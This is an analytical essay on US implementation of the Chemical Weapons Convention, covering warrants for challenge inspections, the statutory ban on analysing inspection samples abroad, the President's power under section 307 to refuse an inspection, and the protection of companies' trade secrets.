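How much the judge learns depends largely on the country that made the accusation. The Convention requires that country to explain the suspected violation in its request and to include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. Article IX, in the version on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires states to refrain from unfounded requests. Hersey and Ventura are right that the Convention sets no standard of proof and that nothing obliges the accuser to reveal a source, but they go too far when they say that the accuser need not produce any evidence.

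Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an American judge considers all the circumstances and asks whether there is a fair probability that a search will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. When the information comes from an informant, the informant's reliability and how he or she learned it matter most. If the accusing state provides invoices for thiodiglycol and a signed statement from a former employee who filled drums with mustard agent in the Ohio warehouse, the judge will probably issue the warrant.

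Suppose the accusing state has intercepted the company's telephone calls. It tells the OPCW only that it has "reliable intelligence", because the details would expose how it listens. The judge then has an accusation without a known source. The state also has a second reason to withhold details, since the American notice to the company must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the state supplied. The word "appropriate" leaves American officials some room to hold details back, but a foreign intelligence service would be reckless to rely on it, because anything it shares to persuade the judge may reach the company before the inspectors arrive.

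The US government can supply the missing evidence itself, which section 305 expressly allows. The FBI could look for former employees, compare the company's purchases with its sales, or check customs records. Probable cause to believe in *any* violation of the act is enough, and wilfully failing to file a required report is a violation, so proof that the company had hidden a declarable quantity of thiodiglycol might get inspectors into the warehouse. But the government, itself under accusation, would have less than a week to build a case against one of its own companies. If the accuser were an adversary such as Iran, the government might have no evidence and little desire to find any.

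If the evidence falls short, the judge has to refuse the warrant. Section 305 provides no alternative, such as an administrative warrant for a shorter or narrower inspection. The company's refusal to consent does not help the government's case either, because courts generally do not treat the use of a constitutional right as a sign of guilt.

This standard works against the purpose of challenge inspections, which is to settle suspicions that nobody can yet prove. A warrant is hardest to get when a state has only fragments of evidence, which is also when a visit would be most useful. An inspection matters less once the state can prove its suspicion, because the FBI could then search the warehouse by itself.

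In practice, consent reduces the harm that the warrant requirement does to inspections. An innocent company publicly accused of making chemical weapons has a strong commercial reason to let inspectors in, especially because managed access lets it cover equipment that would reveal unrelated secrets. The companies most likely to refuse are those with something to hide and those with secrets so valuable that they don't trust a cover to protect them. Outsiders can't tell from a refusal which kind of company they are dealing with.

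### The Convention's allowance for constitutional limits

The negotiators foresaw some of these constitutional problems. Paragraph 41 of Part X obliges a state to allow "the greatest degree of access" to the site while taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. The same paragraph forbids a state to use this allowance to conceal a breach of the treaty. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern in some other way. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site points out that the annexes have the same legal force as the main text. The allowance is therefore fully part of the treaty, though it applies only to challenge inspections.

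If a judge turned down the warrant for the Ohio warehouse, the United States could therefore argue that it had not broken the Convention, but it would still have to offer something else. It could hand over customs and tax records, arrange interviews with willing former employees, and let the inspectors finish sampling outside the fence. It could also go back to the company and propose a visit by one inspector or a look through an open door, both of which the Convention mentions as possible forms of limited access.

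Hersey and Ventura thought the allowance almost useless. They argued that other countries would assume a state that kept inspectors out was hiding something, just as the United States would if Iran cited its citizens' property rights. They also found it hard to imagine any alternative proof beyond the government's word. The first argument is persuasive. The inspectors' final report has to assess how much access and cooperation they received, so every member state would learn that the Americans had kept them out. The second is overstated, because soil and waste water samples can reveal a production site even if its owner denies it. Samples from outside the fence would be much less useful against the Ohio company, because sealed drums in a warehouse may leave no trace outside the site.

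Paragraph 41 refers to *constitutional* obligations, but an ordinary statute also requires the criminal warrant. The United States can rely on the paragraph if the Fourth Amendment demands a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. If an administrative warrant would have satisfied the Constitution, then Congress chose the stricter rule, and the Convention does not excuse a state for restrictions it has chosen. American lawyers have long disagreed about which warrant the Constitution requires, so it is unclear whether the United States would be in breach.

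### Would an administrative warrant have been enough?

The Clinton administration originally thought that judges could issue inspection warrants on "administrative probable cause". John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said so in a May 1994 letter to the Senate majority leader, which Hersey and Ventura quote. S. 610 as introduced took the same approach for both routine and challenge inspections. A judge would have had to issue a warrant on an affidavit that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to that kind of inspection, that everyone had followed the procedures and that the visit would be reasonable.

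Hersey and Ventura gave four reasons why this would fail for challenge inspections. Ordinary homes and businesses have a strong expectation of privacy and no connection with chemical weapons. An inspection is unlikely to find anything, because the weapons are easy to move. Inspectors may look at almost everything, including computer files. Finally, a challenge inspection singles out one site, whereas an administrative warrant depends on a general plan that treats similar sites alike.

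The first two reasons are weak. *Camara* itself concerned a man's home, and it approved warrants for inspections that would find nothing wrong in most of the buildings they covered. The third has some force, but a judge can limit a warrant to certain rooms and records, and Part X already requires inspectors to use the least intrusive methods that will work. The fourth is the serious objection, because a neutral plan replaces individual suspicion in a routine inspection, and a challenge inspection has no such plan. A foreign government picks the target, possibly for reasons of its own, and the accusation is of a grave crime.

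Under *Barlow's*, safety inspectors can get an administrative warrant either under a general inspection plan or on specific evidence of a violation at a single workplace, and that evidence need not meet the standard of a criminal case. By analogy, a judge might accept an accusation with some support, and treat the Council's chance to block the request as a safeguard against malicious accusations. The analogy is imperfect, because an OSHA inspection usually ends in a fine or an order to repair something, while evidence of mustard agent would send people to prison. The FBI agent on the inspection team would make it even harder to present the visit as purely regulatory.

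David Gray proposed in a 1994 law review note to dispense with the warrant altogether. He would have merged the exception for closely regulated industries with the exception for "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement, which the Court had used to uphold drug tests for railway workers. Hersey and Ventura objected that courts had never applied the special needs exception to homes or business premises, and that a government with days to obtain a warrant could not call one impractical. *Patel* has since strengthened their case by holding that, even where a special need exists, a business facing an administrative search must normally have the chance of a neutral review before it is penalized for refusing.

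A search without a warrant would probably have been unconstitutional, while an administrative warrant backed by some specific evidence had a reasonable chance of surviving in court. No challenge inspection was on record by 2016, so American judges had not had to decide. The act that Congress passed a few months after Hersey and Ventura's article met their constitutional objection by requiring probable cause. That requirement also made their practical warning more serious, since they had predicted that the government would rarely have enough evidence for a criminal warrant. Congress could have told judges to try the higher standard first and the lower one if that failed, and left the courts to say whether the lower one was constitutional, but Section 305 does not give judges that choice.

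## Why may no sample leave the United States, and what does that cost verification?

Inspectors who enter an American plant, with the owner's consent or a warrant, may ask for a sample from a tank, pipe or drain. They can test it at the plant, but the Implementation Act forbids anyone to send it to a laboratory abroad, because Congress wanted to keep manufacturers' secrets from foreign chemists. The ban has probably hindered routine inspections very little, because the OPCW rarely takes samples at industrial plants and there seems to be no public record of one going to an outside laboratory. It would hinder verification much more in a serious dispute, when other governments would have to rely on two US government laboratories.

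### How a sample travels under the treaty

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules for sampling. As at the British dye maker, the plant or the host government draws the sample, unless the host has agreed beforehand to let the inspectors do it. Where possible, the inspectors test the sample at the plant with approved equipment they bring, or watch the plant's own staff test it. The host may watch the tests and keep a portion of every sample.

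If the inspectors consider it necessary, they can send the sample off-site for analysis. Only designated laboratories, which the OPCW has tested and approved, may do this work. The Director-General chooses the laboratories and is responsible for the sample's security and confidentiality. At least two laboratories must analyse the sample, so that one laboratory's mistake is not enough to condemn or clear a country. The laboratories return any unused material to the Technical Secretariat, and the inspectors include the results in their final report.

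Inspectors usually take small samples, such as 5 millilitres of an organic liquid (about a teaspoonful) or 250 grams of soil, according to an OPCW leaflet from about 2014. They divide the sample into eight portions, give one to the host country, use two for tests at the plant and set five aside for outside laboratories. If two laboratories disagree, a third can test the same material.

The OPCW also has to prove that nobody has tampered with a sample on the way to the laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory in California, described a rehearsal in 2003. Samples from a mock inspection in Singapore went first to The Hague, where OPCW staff added a control sample, to test whether laboratories detect what is present, and a blank, to test for false positives. The staff packed everything in a steel case and shipped sets to laboratories in Britain, South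 Africa and California. An OPCW inspector from Zimbabwe was at Livermore to check the seals and weights. Paperwork and customs problems delayed the samples by a week.

### What a chemist can learn from a teaspoonful

Firms worry about samples because industrial chemicals are rarely pure. A sample from a reactor also contains leftover ingredients, solvents and by-products, from which a competitor's chemist can work out how the firm makes its product. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be made from ethylene oxide and hydrogen sulphide or from chloroethanol and sodium sulphide, and a trace of chloroethanol would suggest the second method. The proportions of the by-products may suggest the reaction temperature, and a trace of metal may identify a catalyst that took the firm years to develop.

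Tucker reports that Garrity Baker of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, feared that such details would reach competitors. Tucker thought the fear exaggerated, because by 2007 the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. That record is reassuring about the OPCW's own staff, but it is weaker evidence about outside laboratories, because they had received hardly any industrial material to leak.

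A test at the plant reveals less about a firm's secret process than a test in a full laboratory. The inspectors' main instrument is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its compounds, breaks their molecules into charged fragments and records the fragments' masses. Software then compares each compound's pattern of masses, its mass spectrum, with those in a database. The instrument is poor at finding traces of metal catalysts, and a firm can ask the inspectors to set it to report only listed chemicals. The Livermore laboratory has about a dozen kinds of instrument, including one that detects metals in minute amounts.

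Inspectors sometimes need a full laboratory because their instrument's software can't identify compounds that are missing from its database. The OPCW's database held about 5,000 compounds by 2014, while the Convention's schedules cover tens of thousands, most of which nobody has ever made. The schedules cover so many because one entry can include a whole family of molecules. The entry for sarin, for instance, includes many close relatives with different side chains. If a plant made a relative that wasn't in the database, the instrument would record its spectrum but the software would find no match. An inspector who saw only the list of matches would have no reason to suspect anything.

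A good laboratory can identify a compound without a reference spectrum. Livermore's chemists first look for certain elements, such as arsenic for the blister agent lewisite, or phosphorus and fluorine together for sarin. They work out which molecules would fit the readings, make a tiny amount of the most likely one and run it through the same instruments. If the two sets of readings match, they have identified the compound. The OPCW tests this skill regularly. LLNL's *Lab receives OPCW recertification* describes an October 2012 test that included a compound found in no spectral database. Livermore earned an A, but nine of the 23 participating laboratories received a preliminary grade of C or worse. Results like these are a good reason to use two laboratories and keep others in reserve.

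### What American law adds

Section 304(f)(1) of the Implementation Act authorises the State Department to require a firm to provide a sample, and lets the owner decide whether the firm's staff, the inspectors or somebody else present will take it. The owner's choice barely limits the inspectors, since the treaty already has the host take samples unless the host agrees otherwise.

The U.S. Code bars sending inspection samples for analysis to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States", a rule Congress took from the Senate's Condition 18. The ban covers both routine and challenge inspections. It rules out the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague as well as those of America's allies, and it has no exception for an owner who wants a foreign laboratory to test the sample.

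The State Department's *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out the procedure and are still in force. When inspectors ask for a sample, the leader of the American escort team tells the firm, which may provide one voluntarily or explain why it should not have to. If it does not volunteer one, it normally receives a written order. A firm that disobeys may face the penalties for obstructing an inspection, and inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine from $25,000 to $48,119 a day.

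The Commerce Department can interrupt this procedure if it thinks a condition for sampling may not be met. The sample must serve the aims of the inspection and come from the points named in any facility agreement. Taking it must not endanger the plant or delay its work unnecessarily, and the sample must not threaten national security. The State Department then decides with other agencies. The national security condition goes beyond the treaty's sampling rules, because Part II of the annex contains no such exception. The regulation also sets no deadline for the decision, although inspectors at a Schedule 3 plant have only 24 hours.

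For challenge inspections, the regulation lets inspectors take samples from the 50-metre band outside the perimeter only with consent or a criminal warrant, a point the act leaves open. If a judge refused a warrant for the Ohio paint company's warehouse, the inspectors could therefore also be unable to take soil and water samples outside the fence, when they would need a substitute for going inside.

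### How often the ban could matter

The Convention makes sampling optional at Schedule 3 plants and at plants for unscheduled chemicals, but requires it at Schedule 2 plants. Yet inspectors hardly ever took samples at Schedule 2 plants during the treaty's first decade. Britain allowed sampling and encouraged others to do the same, while several governments insisted, without any legal basis, that it was voluntary. The equipment was also hard to transport. It weighed about 1,500 kilograms with its accessories and shipping container, and inspectors often had to move it by scheduled airline. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to make sampling at Schedule 2 plants more common.

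Sampling remained uncommon. The OPCW leaflet reports eight to ten missions a year, apparently counting only those that involved sampling. The Indian delegation's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the OPCW's budget, gives a figure of 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. On those figures, inspectors took samples on at most one visit in 24, or fewer if some of the missions went to military sites. The number of visits has since fallen. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) records that the OPCW met its target of 200 in 2024, and the OPCW planned 210 for 2026.

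Off-site analysis is much rarer still. When Livermore joined the designated laboratories in February 2003, none of them had yet received a sample from a real inspection, only material prepared for tests and exercises. Designated laboratories have since examined samples from Syria, but those came from OPCW investigations of chemical attacks rather than factory inspections. Inspection reports are confidential, so an industrial sample could have gone off site without the public learning of it. Still, the American ban has probably stopped few samples, and perhaps none.

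The ban still does harm, because off-site analysis is meant for the unusual case in which a test at the plant leaves a serious question open. A country considering cheating has to take that possibility into account, even if no sample is ever sent away. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Smithson accepted that inspectors would rarely send samples away, but argued that when they did, the result might decide whether a country had cheated.

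### The loophole argument

Joseph Biden, who had negotiated the conditions of ratification with Helms, attacked the ban on the Senate floor in May 1998. He called it "a huge loophole" and feared that another country might one day follow the American example and use such a ban to hide weapons that it later turned on American troops. By then two governments had told José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, that they would copy the ban, and India is among the countries that later wrote it into law.

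In the 1999 essay *Still Rudderless*, Smithson added that other governments would doubt the impartiality of an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would doubt a suspected country's tests of its own samples. This argument is hard to rebut. If Iran had kept every sample at home and an Iranian military laboratory had found nothing, few senators would have accepted the result as conclusive.

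In response, American officials suggested buying one or more mobile laboratories, of a type the Defense Department had developed, and donating them to the OPCW for use in the United States and in countries it was worried about. White House staff had counted on such a laboratory in 1997.

Smithson expected the plan to fail. A mobile laboratory was not on the list of approved equipment, and adding it would require the consent of the OPCW's member states. Many of them had already supported changes that made the inspectors' instruments less capable, so they were unlikely to welcome a better one from the Pentagon. Until they approved the laboratory, any country could refuse it. She also objected that it had no OPCW accreditation.

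The political objections are stronger than the one about accreditation. The treaty requires the Director-General to oversee standards for mobile equipment, so the OPCW could have certified a mobile laboratory if its members had wanted one. If OPCW inspectors had run it, the United States would not have been analyzing its own sample. But it would still have been only one laboratory, and the treaty requires two when a question is serious enough for off-site analysis.

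### Two laboratories on American soil

The other reply to the critics is that a sample can go off site without leaving the country. In 2000 the State Department chose Livermore to become the second American designated laboratory, alongside the Army's laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland. With two such laboratories, the United States could in principle obey both its own law and the treaty.

Both laboratories are in good standing. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. To receive samples, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. Edgewood had three As, and Livermore had a B followed by two As. The OPCW does not name the four laboratories under suspension, but only those in Poland, Romania and Japan and one of the two in India had grades below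 the requirement.

The arrangement has no margin for failure, however. LLNL's account of its recertification shows how often it would have broken down:

| Period | Edgewood | Livermore | Could two laboratories in the US test a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2003 | Designated | Not yet designated | No |
| At some point in 2006 until 2008 | Suspended | Eligible | No |
| February 2011 to late 2012 | Eligible | Suspended | No |
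| March 2026 | Eligible | Eligible | Yes |

Livermore lost its eligibility in 2011 over a single C grade, which it attributed mainly to its reading of the reporting guidelines rather than to its chemistry. Such suspensions are common, and only eight of the 23 laboratories designated at the time had never had one. A suspension matters little to other countries because the Director-General can send their samples to plenty of other laboratories. In the United States, Livermore's suspension would have forced a choice between breaking the treaty's two-laboratory rule and breaking the Implementation Act, but the choice never arose because no American sample needed to go off site.

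Even with the American laboratories at Edgewood and Livermore both eligible, the United States complies with the treaty only if the Director-General chooses them. He could lawfully do so, because Part II does not bar laboratories in the inspected country. But the choice is his, and the American ban reduces it from 25 eligible laboratories to two, with no third to settle a disagreement between them. If he chose a laboratory in Switzerland and the United States refused to let the sample leave, the refusal would be hard to reconcile with the inspectors' right to send it.

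The treaty also requires laboratories to return unused portions of samples to the Technical Secretariat. The act forbids sending samples abroad "for analysis", which would seem to let the unused portions go to a locked storeroom in The Hague but not to the OPCW's laboratory nearby. American officials might object even to the storeroom, because the State Department's regulation is headed "Requirement that samples remain in the United States".

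### A disputed sample from Texas

Suppose a plant in Texas makes dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant on Schedule 2. During a routine inspection, a worker draws a sample from a waste tank, and the inspectors' instrument detects a second scheduled chemical, diisopropyl methylphosphonate, which the firm has not declared. That compound is a known by-product of making sarin. The firm says its workers rinse the reactor with isopropyl alcohol, and a little of the alcohol must have reacted with the flame retardant. The result is consistent with both sarin production and the firm's account. A full laboratory could help tell them apart by looking for traces of fluorine compounds, because sarin contains fluorine and neither the flame retardant nor the alcohol does.

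Without the American ban, the head of the inspection team would recommend off-site analysis. The Director-General might choose the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland and Verifin in Finland. The United States would keep its own portion of the sample, and the other portions would travel under seal with a control and a blank. Laboratories get 15 days to report in the OPCW's tests, and at that pace the results could be ready before the inspectors' report is due to the Director-General, 30 days after the visit. If neither laboratory found any fluorine compound, the firm's account would have strong support from two countries with no stake in the matter.

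The Implementation Act doesn't change what happens at the plant, but it allows the sealed portions to go only to Edgewood and Livermore. If the Director-General accepts this and neither laboratory finds anything suspicious, most governments would probably be satisfied. Nobody has accused the United States of anything, and a government has little reason to risk its reputation to protect a maker of flame retardants.

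If he insists on the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, the inspectors have to report an unresolved question. The Director-General must then ask the United States for clarification and, if doubts remain, inform the Executive Council. The firm might want the Swiss laboratory to clear its name, but it cannot waive the ban, even though Congress enacted it for the firm's benefit. The firm could send Spiez another sample from the same tank, but without the OPCW's seals nobody could verify the sample's contents or origin.

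The ban does the most damage in a challenge inspection. Suppose Iran has accused the US Army of having the Texas plant make nerve agent. One of the two laboratories belongs to the accused army and the other to the accused government. Everyone would believe them if they reported traces of sarin, because they would be incriminating their own side, but if they reported finding none, they would not convince the governments that didn't already trust the United States, which are the ones the inspection is meant to convince.

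The United States could make its domestic sample analysis more credible without changing the law, because the act requires samples to stay in the country but allows foreign chemists to help analyze them there. The OPCW could send its own controls and blanks to both American laboratories and have inspectors watch every step, and the US government could invite Swiss or Finnish analysts to work alongside the American ones. These measures would make it much harder to swap a sample or suppress a result. But they would take longer than sending samples to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, and the Director-General would have to agree to them during a political crisis.

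Congress could also have written a narrower ban. The 2026 list includes a military laboratory in Iran and others in Russia and China, and an American firm has good reason not to want its process analysed there. The treaty already lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance without giving a reason. A similar right to reject laboratories would have kept American samples out of Tehran while still letting them go to Switzerland. Other countries would have copied that too, and a cheating state could have rejected every laboratory except those in friendly countries. The rule would therefore have needed a limit on how many laboratories a state could reject.

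## Can the President refuse an inspection outright?

American law lets the President refuse any inspection on national security grounds, but a refusal would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives no government that right. There is no public record of a president refusing an inspection. As of late 2026, no country appears to have requested a challenge inspection.

### What section 307 allows

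The President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the ...". This national security exception is a single sentence in section 307 of the Implementation Act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

This standard is very easy to meet, because almost any visit to a plant that also does defence work "may" pose a threat. The President does not have to find that the inspection would reveal a secret, that the harm would be serious, or that managed access could not prevent it. The words "any facility" cover a private dye works as well as an Army depot. The sentence is also not limited to challenge inspections, so a president could refuse a routine visit to a declared plant. The owner has no say in the decision, even if it wants inspectors to clear its name.

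Section 307 requires a refusal to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". That would rule out a refusal meant to hide a nerve agent plant, but the section names no court, council or congressional committee to check the President's reasons. Another part of the act, *22 USC 6723*, bars courts from reviewing a president's objection to an individual inspector. A lawyer could argue that because section 307 has no such bar, judges may review a refusal. The argument would probably fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, that courts do not review how a president uses discretion that a statute grants.

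Congress might not learn of a refusal from the President's annual report, because the act requires the report to cover "inspections made under the Convention", and a refused inspection was never made.

### Who can stop an inspection under the treaty

Article IX of the Convention gives every member state the right to have a challenge inspection carried out "anywhere without delay". The inspected state has no right to refuse, no type of site is exempt, and there is no limit on how many inspections a country may have to accept (Asada, 2006, *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

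Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection, and it has 12 hours to do so. It must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to block it. Members who abstain or miss the meeting in effect help the inspection go ahead. The accuser and the accused have the same effect if they sit on the Council, because neither may take part in the decision. Any eleven members can therefore prevent the Council from blocking an inspection by not voting to block it. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), counted twelve members that would probably have supported a request against Syria in 2018.

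The United States could not count on the Council to block an inspection based on a weak accusation, because 31 governments would have to agree within 12 hours that the request was an abuse. Yet the United States had itself proposed that the inspected state have no right of refusal, in the draft treaty that Bush took to Geneva in 1984. Smithson recalls that the proposal shocked other governments, which until then had monitored arms treaties only from a distance, with satellites and spies.

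The Convention allows for national security through managed access. Suppose Iran accuses a California company that makes coatings for stealth aircraft of producing nerve agent. The company could cover the aircraft, lock away its formulas and let inspectors test the drains and ventilation filters for traces of nerve agent. Section 307 would let the President refuse the inspection entirely, even after the inspectors had landed.

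British experience suggests that a president would rarely need to refuse an inspection outright. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarises what John Walker of the British Foreign Office told a workshop about trial inspections at British government sites. Walker's first lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The evidence is limited because trial inspections up to then had used teams of only about ten people, and a country rehearsing on its own territory faces no hostile accuser. But Britain drew the lesson from sites that held real military secrets.

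### Lawful at home, a breach abroad

In American courts, a treaty and an act of Congress have equal rank, and the later one prevails if they conflict. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), when it ruled against sugar importers who relied on a treaty with the Dominican Republic to escape duties under a later act. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and Congress passed section 307 in October 1998, so section 307 prevails. Judges try to read statutes to avoid conflict with treaties, but section 307 lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility", which leaves them little room to do so.

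The rule determines which law American judges apply, but the United States remains bound by its promise to the other members of the Convention. Those members could cite Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a state from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so a president might question whether Article 27 applies. That would not help much, because the principle is older than the article. Asada quotes the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, which held in 1932 that a state cannot rely even on its own constitution to evade its obligations to another state, and an ordinary statute is a weaker excuse than a constitution.

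Nothing in the Constitution requires a president to refuse an inspection under section 307, so the Convention's allowance for constitutional limits on searches does not excuse such a refusal either. Asada concludes that the United States would breach the Convention if it refused an inspection on national security grounds.

The United States also could not have reserved a right of refusal when it joined, because Article XXII bans reservations to the treaty's articles. It allows reservations to the annexes if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, but the right to a challenge inspection is in Article IX. By October 1998 it was also too late for any reservation, since the United States had been a member for almost eighteen months.

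The other members could do little to make the United States admit the inspectors. They could suspend some of its rights in the OPCW or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. The United States has already openly broken the Convention once, by missing the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying its chemical weapons. In *Train Wreck* (2013), Koplow judged that although the country had not acted in bad faith, this was a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle other parties to respond. American diplomats nevertheless kept the dispute low-key, partly by being more open about the destruction programme. A president who had just turned inspectors away could hardly use the same approach.

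### Does an unused power break the treaty?

International law has no general rule on whether a state breaches a treaty just by passing a law that conflicts with it. The UN's International Law Commission, in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, said that a state breaches some obligations by passing such a law and others only by applying it, especially if officials could apply it without violating the obligation. Section 307 is of the second kind, because it says the President "may" deny a request, so the President can always comply with the treaty by letting the inspectors in. The ban on exporting samples gives officials no such choice. Asada, too, finds a breach only if the United States refuses an inspection.

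Smithson went further and argued that the exception "negates" the duty to accept a challenge inspection at any American site. A ruling on another American statute gives this view some support. In 1999 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered a complaint from the European Communities about Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which let American officials condemn another country's trade practices before the WTO had ruled on them. The panel reasoned that reserving such a power could itself break WTO rules, because the threat alone would disturb trade. But it cleared the United States because the government had formally promised not to use the power in that way.

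Challenge inspections also work partly by deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors at any site has less reason to cheat. By that logic, a standing power to refuse does some harm even if no president uses it. But the panel was interpreting trade rules that protect companies as well as governments, and the Convention does not clearly ban holding such a power in reserve. Section 307 alone therefore probably does not breach the Convention, although it makes America's consent to inspections depend on who is president.

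### The argument over a dormant power

The Clinton administration accepted the clause and played down its importance. According to Smithson, some officials called it boilerplate that would protect the country against frivolous requests, while others said it was harmless because no president would ever use it. These defences conflict, because the clause can protect against such requests only if a president is willing to use it.

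Smithson rejected both. She argued that the Convention already has provisions to deter and punish frivolous or abusive requests. The Council can block a request, and it can also consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the cost of the inspection. Officials could fairly have answered that 31 votes are hard to find and that a malicious request may not be obviously malicious. Even then, managed access would still protect the secrets at the site.

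Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, disputed the claim that the clause was harmless. He told the Senate in May 1998 that if nobody intended to use the clause, it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead" and makes cheats harder to catch. Before the act passed, Smithson similarly warned in Issues in Science and Technology that American exemptions would backfire when other countries refused inspections the United States had requested.

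Domenici's argument is stronger because the clause can do harm before it does any good. The United States gains nothing from it until a president refuses an inspection, but other governments could cite or copy it from the day it became law. Iran objected to the law without waiting for a refusal. Asada notes that when the United States accused Iran of making chemical weapons at the treaty's first review conference in 2003, Iran replied that the United States was violating the Convention, in part through its implementing law. Iran would surely have denied the charge anyway, but section 307 strengthened its reply.

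### The inspection nobody has requested

No president seems to have had a challenge inspection to refuse. Mathews writes in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that some of those who followed the negotiations in 1992 expected at least three or four requests for such inspections a year in the treaty's early years. There were none in the first eight years, and in 2019 Greengarden still described such a request as "uncharted territory". No request has appeared on the public record since. It is harder to be certain whether a president has refused a routine inspection, because the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential and a refusal might never become public.

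Countries have repeatedly accused each other of violations. The United States has accused Iran, and Cuba has accused the United States of violations at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Asada thinks the United States would be legally obliged to accept a challenge inspection there, even if Cuba requested it. More recently, five European countries accused Russia of murdering the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a commentary page from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington.

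Syria offered the clearest opportunity for a challenge inspection. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had found nothing suspicious the previous November. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, though he concedes that Syria might have unlawfully kept the team out.

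AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) describes an OPCW search that found dozens of bombs, rockets and other munitions missing from the country's declarations. Challenge inspections are meant to find such hidden stocks, but by then nobody needed to request one. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) explains that President Assad had fallen in December 2024 and the new government was helping to clear up what he had left behind.

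Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. Asada suggests that an inspection that found nothing might seem to clear a guilty state, and that an accuser might have to expose its intelligence sources. Several governments, including those of China, Iran and Russia, have also argued that an accuser must first exhaust every form of consultation. The treaty's wording does not support this, since it says only that states "should, whenever possible" try consultation first.

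The target might also retaliate by requesting an inspection in the United States, and section 307 makes this worse for the United States. If the United States requested a challenge inspection in Iran, and Iran then requested one at an American weapons laboratory, the President would have to admit the inspectors or break the treaty. If he refused, Iran would have an excellent excuse to refuse inspectors too.

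In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001), Tucker considered section 307 the most damaging of the American exemptions but expected conservatives in Congress to resist repealing it. As a partial remedy, he proposed that President George W. Bush pledge not to use it while in office, which Bush could do without Congress. Tucker thought the United States could then request a challenge inspection without risking that the target country would claim the same right to refuse.

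That was too optimistic, because the target could still cite a statute that would outlast the pledge. But a pledge would have removed the easiest excuse, and the trade panel's ruling suggests that a formal commitment to the other members would carry more legal weight than a speech at home. Neither Bush nor any later president appears to have made the pledge.

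## Which business secrets does the US law protect, and who pays if they leak?

The Implementation Act protects nearly everything that a chemical company would not publish, and if an OPCW inspector leaks it, the US Treasury may have to compensate the company. Most of these rules create consequences for misusing what inspectors learn, rather than limiting their access as a warrant or a presidential refusal can.

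A hypothetical ink maker in New Jersey, for example, buys 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol each year, enough to make its plant subject to inspection, and turns it into an ingredient for ballpoint pen ink. The chemistry is in textbooks, but the company makes its profit from knowing the order in which to feed the chemicals into the reactor and when to change the temperature, so it wastes much less thiodiglycol than its competitors.

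### What counts as a secret

Chemical companies often depend on small advantages like this one but rarely patent them. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which did research for Congress, explained why in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry*. A patent requires the owner to publish the method, some countries do not enforce patents, and a modest improvement to a known process may not qualify for one. The ink maker therefore relies on secrecy. State trade secret laws forbid others to steal its method, but a competitor that works out the same method independently may use it.

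Section 103(g) of the Implementation Act, now in the U.S. Code, defines confidential business information as trade secrets and "commercial or financial information that is privileged and confidential". This includes chemical structures, operating methods, sales, shipments, and anything that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses. The definition therefore covers the order in which the ink maker adds chemicals to its reactor, as well as the quantity of its thiodiglycol, 15 tonnes, which the company must report under the Convention.

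The definition determines which information officials must keep confidential and which leaks can lead to sanctions. It is too broad to serve as a list of what inspectors may not see.

### The declaration

The ink maker's secrets are at risk before any inspector arrives, because its annual declaration goes into government files. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a foreign company, request documents from federal agencies. A 1992 study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which the Office of Technology Assessment cites, found that many chemical companies used consultants or law firms as anonymous go-betweens to obtain their competitors' compliance reports.

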